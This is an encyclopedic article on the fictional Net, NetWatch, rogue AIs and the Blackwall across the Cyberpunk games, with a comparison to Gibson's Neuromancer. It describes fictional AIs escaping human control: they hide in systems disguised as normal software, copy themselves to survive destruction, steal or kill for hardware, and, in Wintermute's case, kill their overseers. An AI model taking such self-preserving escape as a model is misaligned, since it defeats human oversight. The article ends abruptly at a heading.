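# The Blackwall and rogue AIs in the Cyberpunk games, from the tabletop to Cyberpunk 2077

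## The Cyberpunk games and their fictional network

The Blackwall is a barrier in *Cyberpunk*, a series of science-fiction games that began on the tabletop in 1988 and now includes the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020). In the story, a hacker's self-spreading programs wreck the worldwide computer network, the Net, in the early 2020s, and rogue artificial intelligences (AIs) take over what remains. A rogue AI in these games is a self-aware program that no person, company or state controls, whether or not it is hostile to people. NetWatch, the Net's international police force, later shuts off the ruined part of the Net behind the Blackwall.

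Writers have added to this story for almost forty years in rulebooks, adventures and game scripts. They disagree about some of the facts, so it matters which game a detail comes from.

### The games and their editions

Mike Pondsmith designed the first *Cyberpunk*, a tabletop role-playing game, and his company, R. Talsorian Games, published it. One player, the gamemaster, describes the world and the people in it, and each of the others speaks and acts for a single character. Dice decide whether the characters' risky actions succeed. A gamemaster needs a lot of history and geography to draw on, so the rulebooks provide plenty of both. Most of what is known about the older Net comes from these rulebooks.

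| Game | Published | Year of the story |
|---|---|---|
| *Cyberpunk* (later known as *Cyberpunk 2013*) | 1988 | 2013 |
| *Cyberpunk 2020* | 1990 | 2020 |
| *Cyberpunk V3.0* | 2005 | the 2030s |
| *Cyberpunk RED* | 2020 | 2045 |
| *Cyberpunk 2077* (video game) | 2020 | 2077 |
| *Phantom Liberty* (expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*) | 2023 | 2077 |

The first two editions share a world and a mood. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk* entry, both owe much to 1980s science fiction, and their rules stress how cybernetic implants dehumanise the people who wear them. R. Talsorian Games then published a series of adventures, beginning with *Firestorm: Stormfront* (1997), in which a war between corporations causes this world to collapse in the mid-2020s. The company later published two incompatible accounts of what came next.

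*Cyberpunk V3.0* was the first of them. Culture.pl's *Cyberpunk Creator Mike Pondsmith's Exclusive Interview for Digital Cultures 2020* dates it to 2005, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates it to 2006. In its setting, the war has corrupted every digital record and many physical ones, and splinter cultures live among the ruins with little knowledge of their own past. Pondsmith wanted to move the series toward transhumanism, the idea that technology will change what human beings are, but most players did not want that change. The fourth edition dropped many of V3.0's events from the main history. R. Talsorian Games' *The Cyberpunk Red FAQ* (2019) describes V3.0 as a "what if?" scenario in an alternate timeline, along with *Cybergeneration*, a 1993 spin-off about teenagers with superhuman powers. Facts about the Net that appear only in V3.0 are therefore not canon in the later games.

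*Cyberpunk RED* is the second account and the canonical one. *Cyberpunk Red Checklist* (Gray, 2025) dates its boxed starter set, the Jumpstart Kit, to August 2019 and its core rulebook to November 2020. The game shows people rebuilding after the war and connects the world of *Cyberpunk 2020* to the start of *Cyberpunk 2077*. R. Talsorian Games' *The Roleplaying Game of the Dark Future* page places it midway between those two games.

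The video game was made by CD Projekt Red, a Polish studio that had made its name with *The Witcher 3*. Pondsmith advised the studio, and R. Talsorian Games says the two companies worked out a shared timeline from the first edition to 2077. In *Phantom Liberty*, which CD Projekt Red bills as a spy thriller, the same hero enters Dogtown, a walled-off district of the city.

The Cyberpunk games share a timeline, but their details do not always match. PC Gamer's *Major events in the Cyberpunk RPG timeline* follows *Cyberpunk RED* wherever it conflicts with older books. This is sensible for readers who want a single history, but it hides the places where the writers changed their minds.

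### Night City, Arasaka and Militech

The games' history diverges from real history in the 1980s. GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk 2077 dictionary and timeline*, which follows the account in *Cyberpunk RED*, starts with a group of American intelligence and police agencies secretly taking over the US government. A stock market crash in 1994 ruins the country, one American in four ends up homeless, and giant corporations take over roles the state no longer fills. The corporations have their own armies, which they use in serious business disputes.

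Most of the action takes place in Night City, on the coast of California, where the real town of Morro Bay stands. A developer, Richard Night, planned it in 1991 as a city free of crime, and three corporations, including Arasaka, paid for it. An assassin killed Night in 1998. The city was named after him, and organised crime took control of it. *Welcome to Night City 2045 #2* (Gray, 2026), a preview of a new sourcebook, gives this chronology. The corporations later fought their own war to drive out the gangsters and then ran the city themselves.

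Two of these companies, Arasaka and Militech, matter to the story of the Blackwall. Arasaka is a Japanese corporation that sells security and manufactured goods and does much else in secret. Militech is an American company and the world's largest weapons maker. Their rivalry grew into the Fourth Corporate War of the early 2020s, which they fought in the streets of several countries. The Net collapsed during the war.

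The war ended for Night City on 20 August 2023, when a nuclear bomb exploded in Arasaka's headquarters there. Gray puts the death toll from the explosion and its aftermath at nearly a million, while PC Gamer counts half a million dead in the blast and another quarter of a million afterwards. The sources also differ on who detonated the bomb. According to GamesRadar+, a Militech strike team stormed the building with the musician Johnny Silverhand, and unknown people set off the bomb. *Cyberpunk 2077* lets the player relive the attack through Silverhand's memories, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the game says that he detonated the bomb himself.

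The war weakened both companies. Arasaka lost its American business, and Japan's government barred it from trading abroad for ten years. The US government took over Militech. By 2077, Arasaka is back in Night City and stronger than ever, and Militech is still powerful there.

### The Net, netrunners and ICE

In the fiction, the Net began as a communications network much like the real internet, and people could always use it through a screen and keyboard. The cybermodem, invented later, connected the network directly to the nervous system of anyone who could afford one, so that data appeared as a three-dimensional space the user could move through. A set of algorithms called the Ihara-Grubb Transformations then rebuilt the Net so that its layout matched real-world geography. PC Gamer places both developments well before the crash. By then a company's whole existence could depend on the network,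 and corporations fought the Third Corporate War entirely online.

In the interview that Culture.pl reported, Pondsmith recalled that he and his colleagues had thought of the Net as somewhere people went to exchange information or get a particular thing done. They did not foresee that people would hang out there and post pictures of their cats.

A netrunner is a hacker who enters the Net through a direct link to the brain. The link makes a netrunner much faster than someone at a keyboard, but it also gives the network a route into the netrunner's head. Owners of valuable systems protect their data with ICE, short for "intrusion countermeasures electronics", a term the games took from the fiction of William Gibson (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Android* entry, on a related card game, credits him with coining it). Ordinary ICE blocks or delays an intruder, while black ICE uses the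 link to attack the brain and can injure or kill.

*Kitbashing* (2019), from the publisher R. Talsorian Games, shows how this works in play with an example written for the Jumpstart Kit. A netrunner, Redeye, has plugged into an office building's network while two friends search the rooms and exchange fire with the guards. The network has several floors, each with one obstacle or useful thing, and she must take them in order. A password blocks the first. She cracks it and maps the floors below, finding a piece of Black ICE, a Hellhound, on the second, so she starts a program that speeds her up. Then a guard knocks down one of her friends. Redeye sees this because her goggles lay the network over her view of the room, and she briefly stops hacking to shoot the guard.

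Back in the network, she goes down to the second floor. The Hellhound is quicker than she is, and its attack does ten points of damage to her brain, which armour doesn't protect. She destroys it with two attacks and breaks the next password. The files are on the floor below.

Black ICE is a program that acts on its own and can kill a person, and in these games it is ordinary commercial equipment. Netrunners also load it into their cyberdecks, the portable computers they work from, and use it against their enemies. Not every dangerous program in the setting is a rogue AI, since Black ICE such as a Hellhound guards the floor where its owner put it.

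Before the crash, a netrunner could attack a company on the other side of the world from home. In *Cyberpunk RED*, the worldwide Net is dangerous and people rely on separate local networks with few or no connections between them, so a netrunner has to enter the building and plug in. Night City got the first modern network of its own, a CitiNet, in 2030, according to Gray's chronology. Other cities built their own, with strict controls on the connections between them.

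The ruined Net also had a practical purpose. Players of *Cyberpunk 2020* had long complained that hacking was a slow, separate game that left everyone else at the table waiting. R. Talsorian Games acknowledged the problem and presented the new rules as a fix. A ruined Net puts the hacker in the same room as the rest of the team, as the designers intended. Some features of this fictional disaster exist to improve play, so it would be a mistake to read all of them as forecasts about networks.

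By 2077 the Net is in wide use again, though it is smaller and more closely watched than before. Paweł Sasko, the lead quest designer of *Cyberpunk 2077*, described its layers in *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077's Greatest Mysteries* (Wallace, 2020). Everybody uses the first layer through their phones and computers, and the military owns most of it. Netrunners work in the second. The last is cyberspace proper, where the netrunner is "actually inside it", and few people ever go there. The dive overheats the brain, so the netrunner lies in a bathtub while a helper piles on ice. Players cannot explore cyberspace freely. Sasko called it "a storytelling tool", and the game opens it only at set points in the plot, each for a particular meeting or discovery. Players therefore learn about the far side of the Blackwall from a handful of scripted scenes and from what they read or hear elsewhere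 in the city.

### The premise of Cyberpunk 2077

In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the player controls V, a mercenary in Night City who can be a man or a woman. A local crime boss hires V and a friend, Jackie Welles, to steal an experimental chip, the Relic, from the hotel suite of Yorinobu Arasaka, the son of the corporation's founder. While they are hiding there, Yorinobu murders his father. Jackie dies in the escape, and because the chip's case is damaged, V has to carry the Relic in a socket in their own head. The crime boss then shoots V and has the body dumped, but the Relic revives V. According to CD Projekt Red's starter booklet for the game, the chip repairs the damaged brain but also begins to overwrite its neurons with the memories and personality of Johnny Silverhand, the musician from the attack of 2023, who has been dead for more than fifty years. The chip holds his engram, a stored copy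 of his mind, which Arasaka made with a program called Soulkiller. V can see Johnny and argue with him. Removing the chip would kill V, who has perhaps weeks left before Johnny replaces V completely. The search for a cure leads beyond the Blackwall to Johnny's former girlfriend Alt Cunningham, who first wrote Soulkiller, or at least to something that bears her name.

### Dates in the story

These are the dates in the common timeline on which the rest of the story hangs.

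| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Alt Cunningham writes Soulkiller, and Arasaka kidnaps her. A concert by Johnny Silverhand outside Arasaka's Night City offices ends in a riot. |
| Early 2020s | The DataKrash: programs released by the hacker Rache Bartmoss make the Net unusable. |
| 2023 | A nuclear bomb destroys Arasaka's headquarters in Night City. Johnny Silverhand dies. |
| 2044 | NetWatch closes off the Old Net, the part lost in the DataKrash, behind the Blackwall. |
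| 2045 | The present day of *Cyberpunk RED*. |
| 2077 | V steals the Relic. The events of *Phantom Liberty* fall in the same year. |

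## What artificial intelligences are in the tabletop games

A true AI in the tabletop games can reason and talk, knows that it exists and might die, and has desires and emotions. The *Cyberpunk RED* rulebook (Pondsmith, Hutt and colleagues, 2020) dates the first one to 2013, at a facility of the company Microtech in Sunnyvale, California, about nine years before the DataKrash destroyed the fictional Net. By 2020, AIs were assisting the five justices of the US Supreme Court and keeping outsiders away from children who attended school through the Net, according to Cyberpunk Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, a fan-written article that takes both details from the 1992 sourcebook *Home of the Brave*.

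AIs have different factions and goals, and Pondsmith and colleagues call it a mistake to treat them all as a single menace, as people in the story tend to do. The fullest classification has five kinds. Cyberpunk Wiki lists them all and, for the strangest, cites *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the Net* (1993), a supplement presented as Bartmoss's own discoveries. Bartmoss, a hacker who later wrecks the Net, is hardly a neutral source. The *RED* rulebook covers only three of the five in any detail.

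### The five kinds

A dedicated heuristic controller is the simplest kind of AI. It is programmed for one task and has only limited self-awareness. It has no recorded ambitions beyond that task, and it presumably notices people only as far as the work requires.

Symbolic Analysis AIs think like human beings because their makers designed them to. Most work as personal secretaries or online assistants, so they have to notice people, and they are good at giving advice.

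A Soulkilled Pseudo Intellect was once a human being, whose mind the program Soulkiller copied into the Net, often against the person's will. Arasaka made many of these "ghosts" out of its enemies and rivals. Pondsmith and colleagues describe them as otherwise indistinguishable from Symbolic Analysis AIs. Most want a safe place to live where they will be left alone, so they gather around abandoned corporate mainframes or in the computer systems of empty cities. They remember being people, which makes them the easiest AIs for a human to understand. Cyberpunk Wiki classes minds extracted from the dying as a subtype of Symbolic Analysis but lists Soulkilled Pseudo Intellects separately. The overlap probably comes from combining books published at different times.

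Transcendental Sentience AIs have no maker. They emerged from the huge operating systems that ran whole regions of the Net, as a result of the Ihara-Grubb Transformations, the algorithms that gave the Net its map-like layout. *RED* dates those algorithms to 2014, so these AIs must be younger than the one at Microtech. In the *Guide*, as Cyberpunk Wiki reports it, Bartmoss argues that most regions of the Net had become such minds and says he had communicated with them. He thought they were the Net itself rather than its operators. The wiki names seven, among them Akira in Japan, Rusty in the American Rustbelt and the Duchess in the Soviet Union. Bartmoss had found no such mind in the region called Orbitsville, and its absence scared him. Another netrunner, Spider Murphy, did not believe any of this, and most programmers and AI psychoanalysts dismissed the idea.

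If Bartmoss was right, such an AI may not know that anything exists outside itself. It would take a passing netrunner for another subroutine, and might decide to delete it. It could kill someone without hostility, or without knowing that a person was there.

*RED* is firmer on this point. Pondsmith and colleagues write that these AIs cannot understand any existence but their own and that conventional communication with them is impossible. Yet in the 2040s NetWatch tries to negotiate with them, because they seem to be the only entities able to control all the other digital factions. The rulebook doesn't explain how NetWatch could negotiate with minds that cannot conceive of anyone else. The digitised dead act as go-betweens, and this may be the solution, since they live inside the Net and so perhaps inside what the AI takes to be itself.

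Critical Pathway Plateau AIs arise by accident, when a very complex program that a company built for another purpose becomes conscious. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, a mind may form once a processing network made of holographic crystal has enough links for its parts to process and recognise one another's data. Running general-purpose controllers on a large mainframe can have the same result. The first such AI, Mark I, appeared in Microtech's military tactical simulator in 2013. A man named Stephen Law took the credit, though it was pure luck. Nobody created an AI made of software alone until 2018.

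No one planned these minds, so no one can predict their personalities. Some pass for human, while others are completely alien. According to Pondsmith and colleagues, they all want bandwidth and storage space, and will steal or even kill people to get it. They are well aware of human beings, who own most of the machines they want. This is the kind of AI that NetWatch and the media most often call "rogue".

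The rulebook also puts the R.A.B.I.D.S. in this category. These are self-replicating killer programs that Bartmoss modelled on himself and left in the Net, separately from the DataKrash virus, to attack his corporate enemies. They fit the category badly because he wrote them on purpose, though he may not have intended the hatred they developed for everyone they met. The category therefore seems to include whatever NetWatch fears as well as whatever arose by accident.

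### How a rogue AI stays alive

"Rogue" describes what an AI has done and can apply to more than one kind of AI. In *RED*, it means an AI that no longer wants to work for people and has slipped away into the Net. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, according to the game's database as reproduced on Cyberpunk Wiki, rogue AIs instead come into being when the DataKrash makes existing AIs mutate.

A runaway AI still needs a computer to run on. Pondsmith and colleagues explain that it looks for an abandoned or unused mainframe. It can live for a while in the Net's sub-processors and relay stations, but it is extremely vulnerable there and must eventually move on.

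Cyberpunk Wiki describes four ways of managing this in the 2020s, in a passage for which it names no book:

- The AI bargains with another AI and sublets part of its space.
- It moves into a system that has no mind and does that system's normal work, so that the owner notices nothing.
- It invades another AI, "kills" it and takes its place.
- If it is about to be destroyed, it "spores". It copies its highest functions into a small compressed file and attaches a simple program that searches for hardware. It then sends many copies through the Net, and any copy that finds room unpacks itself.

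Each of these methods has a drawback. A tenant depends on its landlord, and an AI in disguise has to spend part of its effort running someone else's payroll or traffic lights. Sporing saves only the highest functions, so the unpacked copy may be missing much of the original, and more than one copy may survive. None of the four methods requires a plan to harm people, but all of them need hardware, and nearly all the hardware in the 2020s belongs to someone.

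AIs in hiding also had to worry about programs called Angels, which monitored data transfers and long-distance links in the 2020s and investigated anything unusual before a human had to. Some AIs had the title of "Powers", after the rank of angels that fights God's wars. The wiki describes a few AIs as godlike and well aware of how limited human intellect is; they treat people as ignorant. Others behave in ways that resemble megalomania or schizophrenia in humans.

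### Why NetWatch was founded

Rogue AIs may not have been the reason the world set up NetWatch. Cyberpunk Wiki says it was created to protect humanity from both criminal netrunners and rogue AIs, and links its founding to the Angels. But the wiki places the Angels in the 2020s, too late to have led to NetWatch's founding, and cites no book for the claim.

The *RED* rulebook has a less dramatic but better-supported explanation. NetWatch grew out of a security company in London. In 2013 a treaty between the United States and the "EuroTheatre", the games' name for Europe as a political bloc, established it worldwide. It was technically independent of governments, although governments and large corporations paid for most of its work. Before the war its job was to patrol the Net for illegal activity, with territories that followed the regions of the Ihara-Grubb map. The rulebook also says that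 NetWatch attracted the best netrunners because they enjoyed fighting top criminal hackers one on one.

*RED* dates the treaty and the first true AI to the same year but draws no connection between them. In 2016, when two financial firms fought the Third Corporate War across the Net, NetWatch policed people, limiting access and making sweeps that ended in arrests and deaths. According to the rulebook, NetWatch was a computer crime agency that later became responsible for containing AIs.

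### What the games took from Gibson and Williams

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names two novels that influenced the early editions, William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and Walter Jon Williams's *Hardwired* (1986). *Neuromancer* has a police force that regulates AIs, a recording of a hacker's mind, and an AI that becomes the whole network. All three have counterparts in the games.

In Gibson's novel, a company may own an AI, but the law forbids the AI to make itself smarter. The Turing police enforce this law, and every AI carries a device that can destroy it. An AI called Wintermute secretly recruits a hacker, Case, to help it break free. Three Turing agents arrest Case at an orbital resort for conspiring to augment an AI, and one of them compares this to making a pact with demons. Wintermute kills all three agents with machines it controls remotely.

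NetWatch resembles the Turing police as an international force with authority over the network, but *RED*'s account of AIs leaves out the restrictions on the AIs themselves. It has no legal limit on their intelligence and no built-in means of destroying them, so a discontented AI can leave and look for a mainframe. Wintermute can't leave unless Case breaks through its owners' defences while someone else speaks a password that its builders made it unable to know.

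Case's partner in the break-in is a recording of his dead teacher, McCoy Pauley, known as the Dixie Flatline. The recording talks and jokes like Pauley and hacks as well as he did, but it cannot change. When Case switches it off and on again, it doesn't remember the conversation they just had. It asks him to erase it when the job is over. The games kept the idea of a hacker who lives on as data, but their ghosts can remember and make plans, and most of them want to go on existing.

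Wintermute aims to join with a second AI, Neuromancer, which has the personality Wintermute lacks. They succeed, and the merged AI tells Case that it is now the matrix, Gibson's word for the whole network. Life on Earth goes on much as before, and the new mind is more interested in another of its kind that it has detected near Alpha Centauri. Bartmoss's claim about AIs that *are* the Net describes something very similar, but the games have regional minds instead of a single one, without a plan behind them. In *Neuromancer*, a member of the family that owns both AIs had planned their union, whereas the Transcendental Sentience AIs come from a change people made to the network's layout for convenience.

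In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), the joined mind has broken up, and its parts appear to hackers as the loa, the spirits of Haitian Vodou. Bobby Newmark, a beginner, nearly dies attacking a system, and something in the network saves him. Lucas and Beauvoir then tell him that they deal with Legba, the loa of roads and communication, and with other loa. Beauvoir says Bobby can also think of this in technical terms, with the priestess Jackie as a cyberdeck and the snake spirit Danbala as a program that runs on it. Beauvoir doesn't insist on either description, because both get results. Near the end, Baron Samedi, the loa of the graveyard, enters a billionaire's private simulation and kills him.

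The tabletop books have the same uncertainty about whether something in the network is a program or a god, but they use angelic titles in place of the loa. *Cyberpunk 2077* brings Vodou back with a gang of netrunners, the Voodoo Boys. *The World is a Maze of Illusions* (Moyzhes and Sebag, 2025) connects the video game's world to Gibson's trilogy and describes it as "enchanted", in the sense scholars use when discussing premodern belief. Such a world is full of nonhuman minds whose outlook is partly like ours and partly incomprehensible, and people in it can't be sure who or what caused an event. The paper is about religion in the 2020 game, but this description fits the regional AIs of the 1993 *Guide* at least as well.

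Players borrowed from Gibson too. In the unofficial supplement *MAAS-NEOTEK GUIDES*, Syberman takes the portable AI companion from his third novel, *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), and gives it a designer and a history.

The connection with Williams is more direct, because he worked on the games. R. Talsorian published *Hardwired: The Sourcebook* in 1989, and Williams designed it to represent the world of his novel. The sourcebook is set in 2151, outside the common timeline. The *RED* rulebook, published in 2020, lists him in its special thanks.

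In *Hardwired*, Reno, a friend of the smuggler Cowboy, loses his body and survives as data in the computer network. He later uses a program called Black Mind to write himself over the mind of a corporate executive, which gives him a new body and a powerful position. The games separate these two steps. In *RED*'s timeline, human clones are viable by 2010, but nobody can put a personality into one. Alt Cunningham designs Soulkiller three years later to solve this problem, but the transfer into a body fails. A digitised person in the tabletop games therefore stays in the Net and competes with the other AIs for somewhere to live. *Cyberpunk 2077* adds the return to a body with the Relic, which writes Johnny Silverhand over V, although neither of them chose it.

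## The DataKrash and the loss of the Net

Until 2022, an AI on the run had to hide in machines that companies owned and watched. Then the companies lost their network, and *Cyberpunk RED* has the fullest account of how. The hacker Rache Bartmoss had written a virus that scrambled data all over the world and killer programs that attacked anyone who entered the Net. NetWatch ended public access to the Net in March 2023.

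### Rache Bartmoss and his letter

Pondsmith and colleagues describe Bartmoss as a brilliant and insane master hacker. He had enemies among the big corporations but was willing to help Militech. Early in the Fourth Corporate War, Militech feared that Arasaka's netrunners would overwhelm it with Soulkiller, so it began to pick them off. Bartmoss played a leading part in some of the attacks.

The editions disagree about what became of him. According to the games site GameLuster's summary of the older books, he was half-dead on life support in a hidden room in Night City when a projectile from orbit destroyed his apartment, and nobody knew whether it had been aimed at him. In *RED*, an assassination team kills him in 2022, and moments later Arasaka flattens his apartment block from orbit. An article in TheGamer, based on an interview with *Cyberpunk 2077* quest director Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz,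 has him imprisoned in cryostasis in 2077. That contradicts *RED*, where his death sets off the virus.

*Cyberpunk 2077* also contains a letter in which Bartmoss explains himself. VGBaike's *Chapter I* page reproduces it with an introduction by a character called Maria Jimenez, who says he published it just before releasing the R.A.B.I.D.S., his killer programs. Bartmoss writes that people had expected the Net to give the voiceless a voice and unite a divided humanity, but it took away their privacy and free will because the corporations had shaped it. He compares the Net to water that runs into people's minds and freezes, and adds that ice is brittle and one good blow will shatter it. He tells his readers to watch what happens that day.

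"Ice" is also the games' word for the programs that guard data, so it isn't clear what he means to break. He could mean the companies' defences. This reading is supported by the database entry on AI in *Cyberpunk 2077*, as copied on Cyberpunk Wiki. According to the entry, he targeted the corporate data fortresses, the protected systems where companies kept their secrets, to steal the data and release it into the Net. He could also mean the Net itself, which he calls past saving. Neither plan involves AIs.

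### How the Net fell

In *RED*, Bartmoss prepared the attack eight years before it began. The Ihara-Grubb Transformations, a set of algorithms, went out to the world's computers in 2014 and redesigned the Net in about ten hours. Months earlier, Bartmoss had put a backdoor, disguised as a pornographic file, on the computer of Manny Ihara, one of the two people the algorithms are named after. He used it to hide his virus in the algorithms, so everyone who connected to the redesigned Net also installed the virus.

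Pondsmith and colleagues compare the DataKrash virus to a virus built into every copy of Windows. It was already everywhere when it started to work, so defenders could not stop it from spreading between computers, as they can try to do with an ordinary virus.

Bartmoss had connected the virus to a dead man's switch, which released it two weeks after his death. At first people noticed only lost files and a few changed lines of code. Then the virus spread, erasing and rewriting data at random. Companies could no longer keep reliable records or track their money, and the United States government went bankrupt within minutes.

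According to the rulebook's timeline, the virus infested 78.2% of the Net in 2022. The figure is odd because every computer already had the virus, but it may count only the places where the virus had become active.

According to GameLuster's account of the older books, the virus also swapped files' headers, the labels that identify their contents, and produced countless altered versions of the files. It sent copies of companies' and governments' secret plans to their intended victims, who could not tell whether the plans they received were real or corrupted.

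NetWatch could repair the damage for a while. Its leader, Magnificent Curtis, then realised that getting rid of the virus would mean removing the operating system from almost every computer and cyberdeck on Earth.

By then people in the Net also had to contend with the R.A.B.I.D.S. (Roving Autonomous Bartmoss Interface Drones), which Bartmoss had based on a twisted version of Soulkiller. With Bartmoss dead, nobody could restrain them, and they copied themselves until there were hundreds of thousands.

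On 5 March 2023, NetWatch shut down the Net, which Bartmoss had already made unusable. Curtis and a body called the I-G Overwatch Council gave up and sent out a wave of code that broke the protocols through which computers and cyberdecks reached cyberspace. The war had meanwhile wrecked many of the land lines and undersea cables that carried the Net.

### Which year, and which book

Some accounts date the crash to 2022 and others to 2023. Both dates fit *RED*, in which the virus starts in 2022 and NetWatch shuts down the Net in 2023. The 2019 Jumpstart Kit also puts the start in 2022, according to Cyberpunk Wiki. The core rulebook's timeline doesn't list the Net as "officially down" until 2025, when the war ends.

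The release of the R.A.B.I.D.S. is harder to date. R. Talsorian Games wrote in 2019 that Bartmoss released them towards the end of the war, but in the rulebook he is killed early in it. Both can be true only if he left the programs behind to emerge after his death. But in the *Cyberpunk 2077* letter he tells people to watch out "today", which suggests that he was alive and chose the day himself.

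The DataKrash appeared in print before *RED*. GameLuster's summary of the late-1990s *Firestorm* adventures and *Cyberpunk V3.0* includes the virus, the dead man's switch and the R.A.B.I.D.S. The summary covers the two together, so the crash was in print by the time V3.0 came out, in 2005 or 2006, and perhaps some years earlier. V3.0 gives the present only as "203X" because the crash has left people without reliable electronic clocks. *RED* dropped many of V3.0's events but kept its ruined Net.

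### Where the dangerous AIs came from

*RED* and *Cyberpunk 2077* explain the danger differently. In *RED*, the virus lets AIs and digitised people travel freely through what is left of the Net, but it doesn't alter how they think. Pondsmith and colleagues suggest that Bartmoss may have arranged this as a favour to his old friend Alt Cunningham, who by then was living in the Net as data. In the later 2020s, AIs slip into the old networks of wrecked cities to look for others who might join her refuge, the Ghost World. The R.A.B.I.D.S., which Bartmoss made himself, are much more dangerous.

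According to the database entry in *Cyberpunk 2077*, military AIs built to break through an enemy's security in the Net existed before the crash. Bartmoss's attack on the data fortresses led to a full-scale war in cyberspace, which made AIs mutate into something deadly.

The entry doesn't explain how a mass theft of data became a war. Another in-game text, a history of the Fourth Corporate War on VGBaike, gives part of the explanation. Arasaka and Militech were already fighting in the Net with experimental viruses, lethal ICE, and AI-like programs that could hide there for long periods and attack at the right moment. When Bartmoss broke open the data fortresses, these weapons would have had new targets everywhere, and companies with ruined records would have struggled to recall them.

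Cyberpunk Wiki adds that the R.A.B.I.D.S. freed the military AIs, which then mutated. It cites the game for this, but the database entry it reproduces doesn't mention the R.A.B.I.D.S. The wiki's version is plausible, since programs that attack corporate systems might well release whatever those systems hold. There is also no explanation of what "mutate" means here. The AIs might have rewritten themselves, or the virus might have corrupted them as it corrupted everything else.

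Tomaszkiewicz told TheGamer that nobody knows how advanced these AIs have become, because they operated for many years "without any checks or controls". He also said that the old network could not be shut down, because it had too many servers around the world. In *RED*, NetWatch does shut it down, but the two accounts may be compatible. NetWatch broke people's means of reaching cyberspace in March 2023, and the servers could have kept running with only AIs using them. The rulebook fits this reading, because NetWatch goes back in during the decade before 2045 and fights the R.A.B.I.D.S. for three years. It loses and closes the main routes into the Old Net, some years before a later barrier, the Blackwall, enters the story of *Cyberpunk 2077*.

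### The Net in 2045

R. Talsorian Games describes the local networks of *RED* as islands in a sea of physical space. Dedicated cables and laser links connect some of them. Most cities have Data Pools, public information systems that residents contribute to, but each covers only its own city. NetWatch oversaw the construction of the CitiNets.

The look of the Net has also changed. Around 2035, programmers developed a language called META to make the surviving operating systems work together. META handles graphics badly, so it can't reproduce the huge landscapes of the old Net, and netrunners see simpler images in their goggles instead.

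People are also more careful about AI. Cyberpunk Wiki reports that the use of true AIs was restricted after the war because of the destruction they caused. The Agent, a pocket device that has replaced the mobile phone, can screen calls, choose presents and order food. But Pondsmith and colleagues stress that it is only a set of linked programs that learn from their owner.

Much of what people knew before the war is still in the Old Net, and some netrunners risk their lives to loot it. Saburo Arasaka, the head of the Arasaka corporation, saw early on what the virus could do and began to collect uninfected knowledge in a secure database at the company's Night City headquarters. Johnny Silverhand and the mercenary Morgan Blackhand raided the headquarters in August 2023 to steal or destroy the database, and the raid ended in the nuclear explosion.

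In the older version that GameLuster recounts, Arasaka also released an engineered virus that destroyed the paper used for almost every document printed since the 1970s. With the digital records scrambled and the paper gone, only Arasaka would have known what was true. People in V3.0 give information a "veracity index", a rating of how far they can trust it.

### Why the designers wanted a smaller Net

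In an interview about *Cyberpunk 2077*, Pondsmith said the biggest problem with netrunning in the older game was its "Gibson-esque worldview", in which a hacker flies around a vast cyberspace. This works for Case in *Neuromancer* because nearly everyone around him does the same, but at a gaming table only one player goes into the Net while the others go off to get beer and pizza. Pondsmith wanted to put the Net "back into a box that was usable" and to force the netrunner to stay with the group.

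He also wanted netrunners to be in danger. AltChar's *Cyberpunk 2077 stepped away from Neuromancer Netrunning* (2019) quotes him complaining about hackers who open doors from a comfortable chair. He wanted netrunners to hack particular things instead of flying through cyberspace, so he studied computer architecture and brought in two friends who worked in computer security.

The rules of *RED* do this with distance and time. A netrunner has to be within six metres of an access point, and a wall usually blocks the connection. On each turn of about three seconds, the netrunner can take either one action in the room or several in the network, from two for a beginner to five for an expert. A fight and a hack can therefore happen at the same time.

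Leaving is difficult too. Netrunners who disconnect properly have to start over if they return, because the network resets its defences. Those who simply run out of range suffer the effects of every Black ICE program they have met and failed to destroy. If guards burst in, the netrunner has to either stay and risk being shot or run and suffer those effects, so armed teammates have a reason to stay close.

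A year after *Cyberpunk Red* came out, EN World's reviewer wrote that its new networks, with their single path of risks and rewards, had at first seemed to make things too easy.

The crash solved other problems as well. In his foreword to *RED*, Pondsmith writes that by 2013 players had seen and fought everything in the old setting, and that it needed a reset. He also needed a setting that could develop into the world of CD Projekt Red's video game. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Mike Pondsmith Talks Reinventing Cyberpunk*, he said that his biggest difficulty with 2077 was explaining why technology had advanced so much less than it should have in fifty years. He didn't mention the crash there, but the loss of the network and many of the world's records helps explain the slow progress.

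This explains why *RED* kept the DataKrash but may not explain why the writers invented it, since V3.0 had a ruined Net at least thirteen years before Pondsmith gave the interview.

### Liberator or criminal

Jimenez introduces Bartmoss's letter by asking whether NetWatch was right to call him a criminal, or whether the media were right to call him a madman. She hints that somebody suppressed the letter, which invites players to take his side. His case has some merit, because the corporations in these games spy on people and fight wars in the streets, and publishing their secrets could have weakened them.

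The virus was a poor tool for that purpose because it filled the world with altered copies of documents, and people can't use a company's secrets against it unless they know the documents are real. It also destroyed everyone else's records. The dead man's switch counts against him too, since a man who wanted to free the public would hardly make them wait until someone killed him. Pondsmith and colleagues present the R.A.B.I.D.S. as a parting insult to his corporate enemies. If the letter is accurate and he chose the day himself, he can't have been avenging his own death.

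Bartmoss certainly intended to plant the virus and to send the R.A.B.I.D.S. after companies such as Arasaka. He probably didn't intend them to kill everyone they met, but that is a weak defence, because he had built lethal programs that could copy themselves and left nobody else able to control them.

People other than Bartmoss built the military AIs as weapons, and Arasaka and Militech were filling the Net with similar programs before he struck. Nothing in his letter or stated aims suggests that he wanted AIs to take over the Net, though he did more than anyone else to drive people out of it.

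## How the Blackwall was built and what it does

Even after NetWatch closed the main routes into the Old Net, netrunners kept finding back doors. Pondsmith and colleagues describe the NetWatch of those years as "a police force without a beat". Its agents worked mostly as lifeguards, looking for intruders who were being torn apart by the Old Net's programs, pulling them out, and fleeing before the worst of the Black ICE arrived. Agents and netrunners alike called the Old Net the Dungeon.

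The Blackwall was a more permanent solution. It is a software barrier meant to stop rogue AIs from crossing from the part of the Net that people have lost into the part they still use. That much is consistent across the games, but their accounts of who built it and what it is differ.

### Who built it

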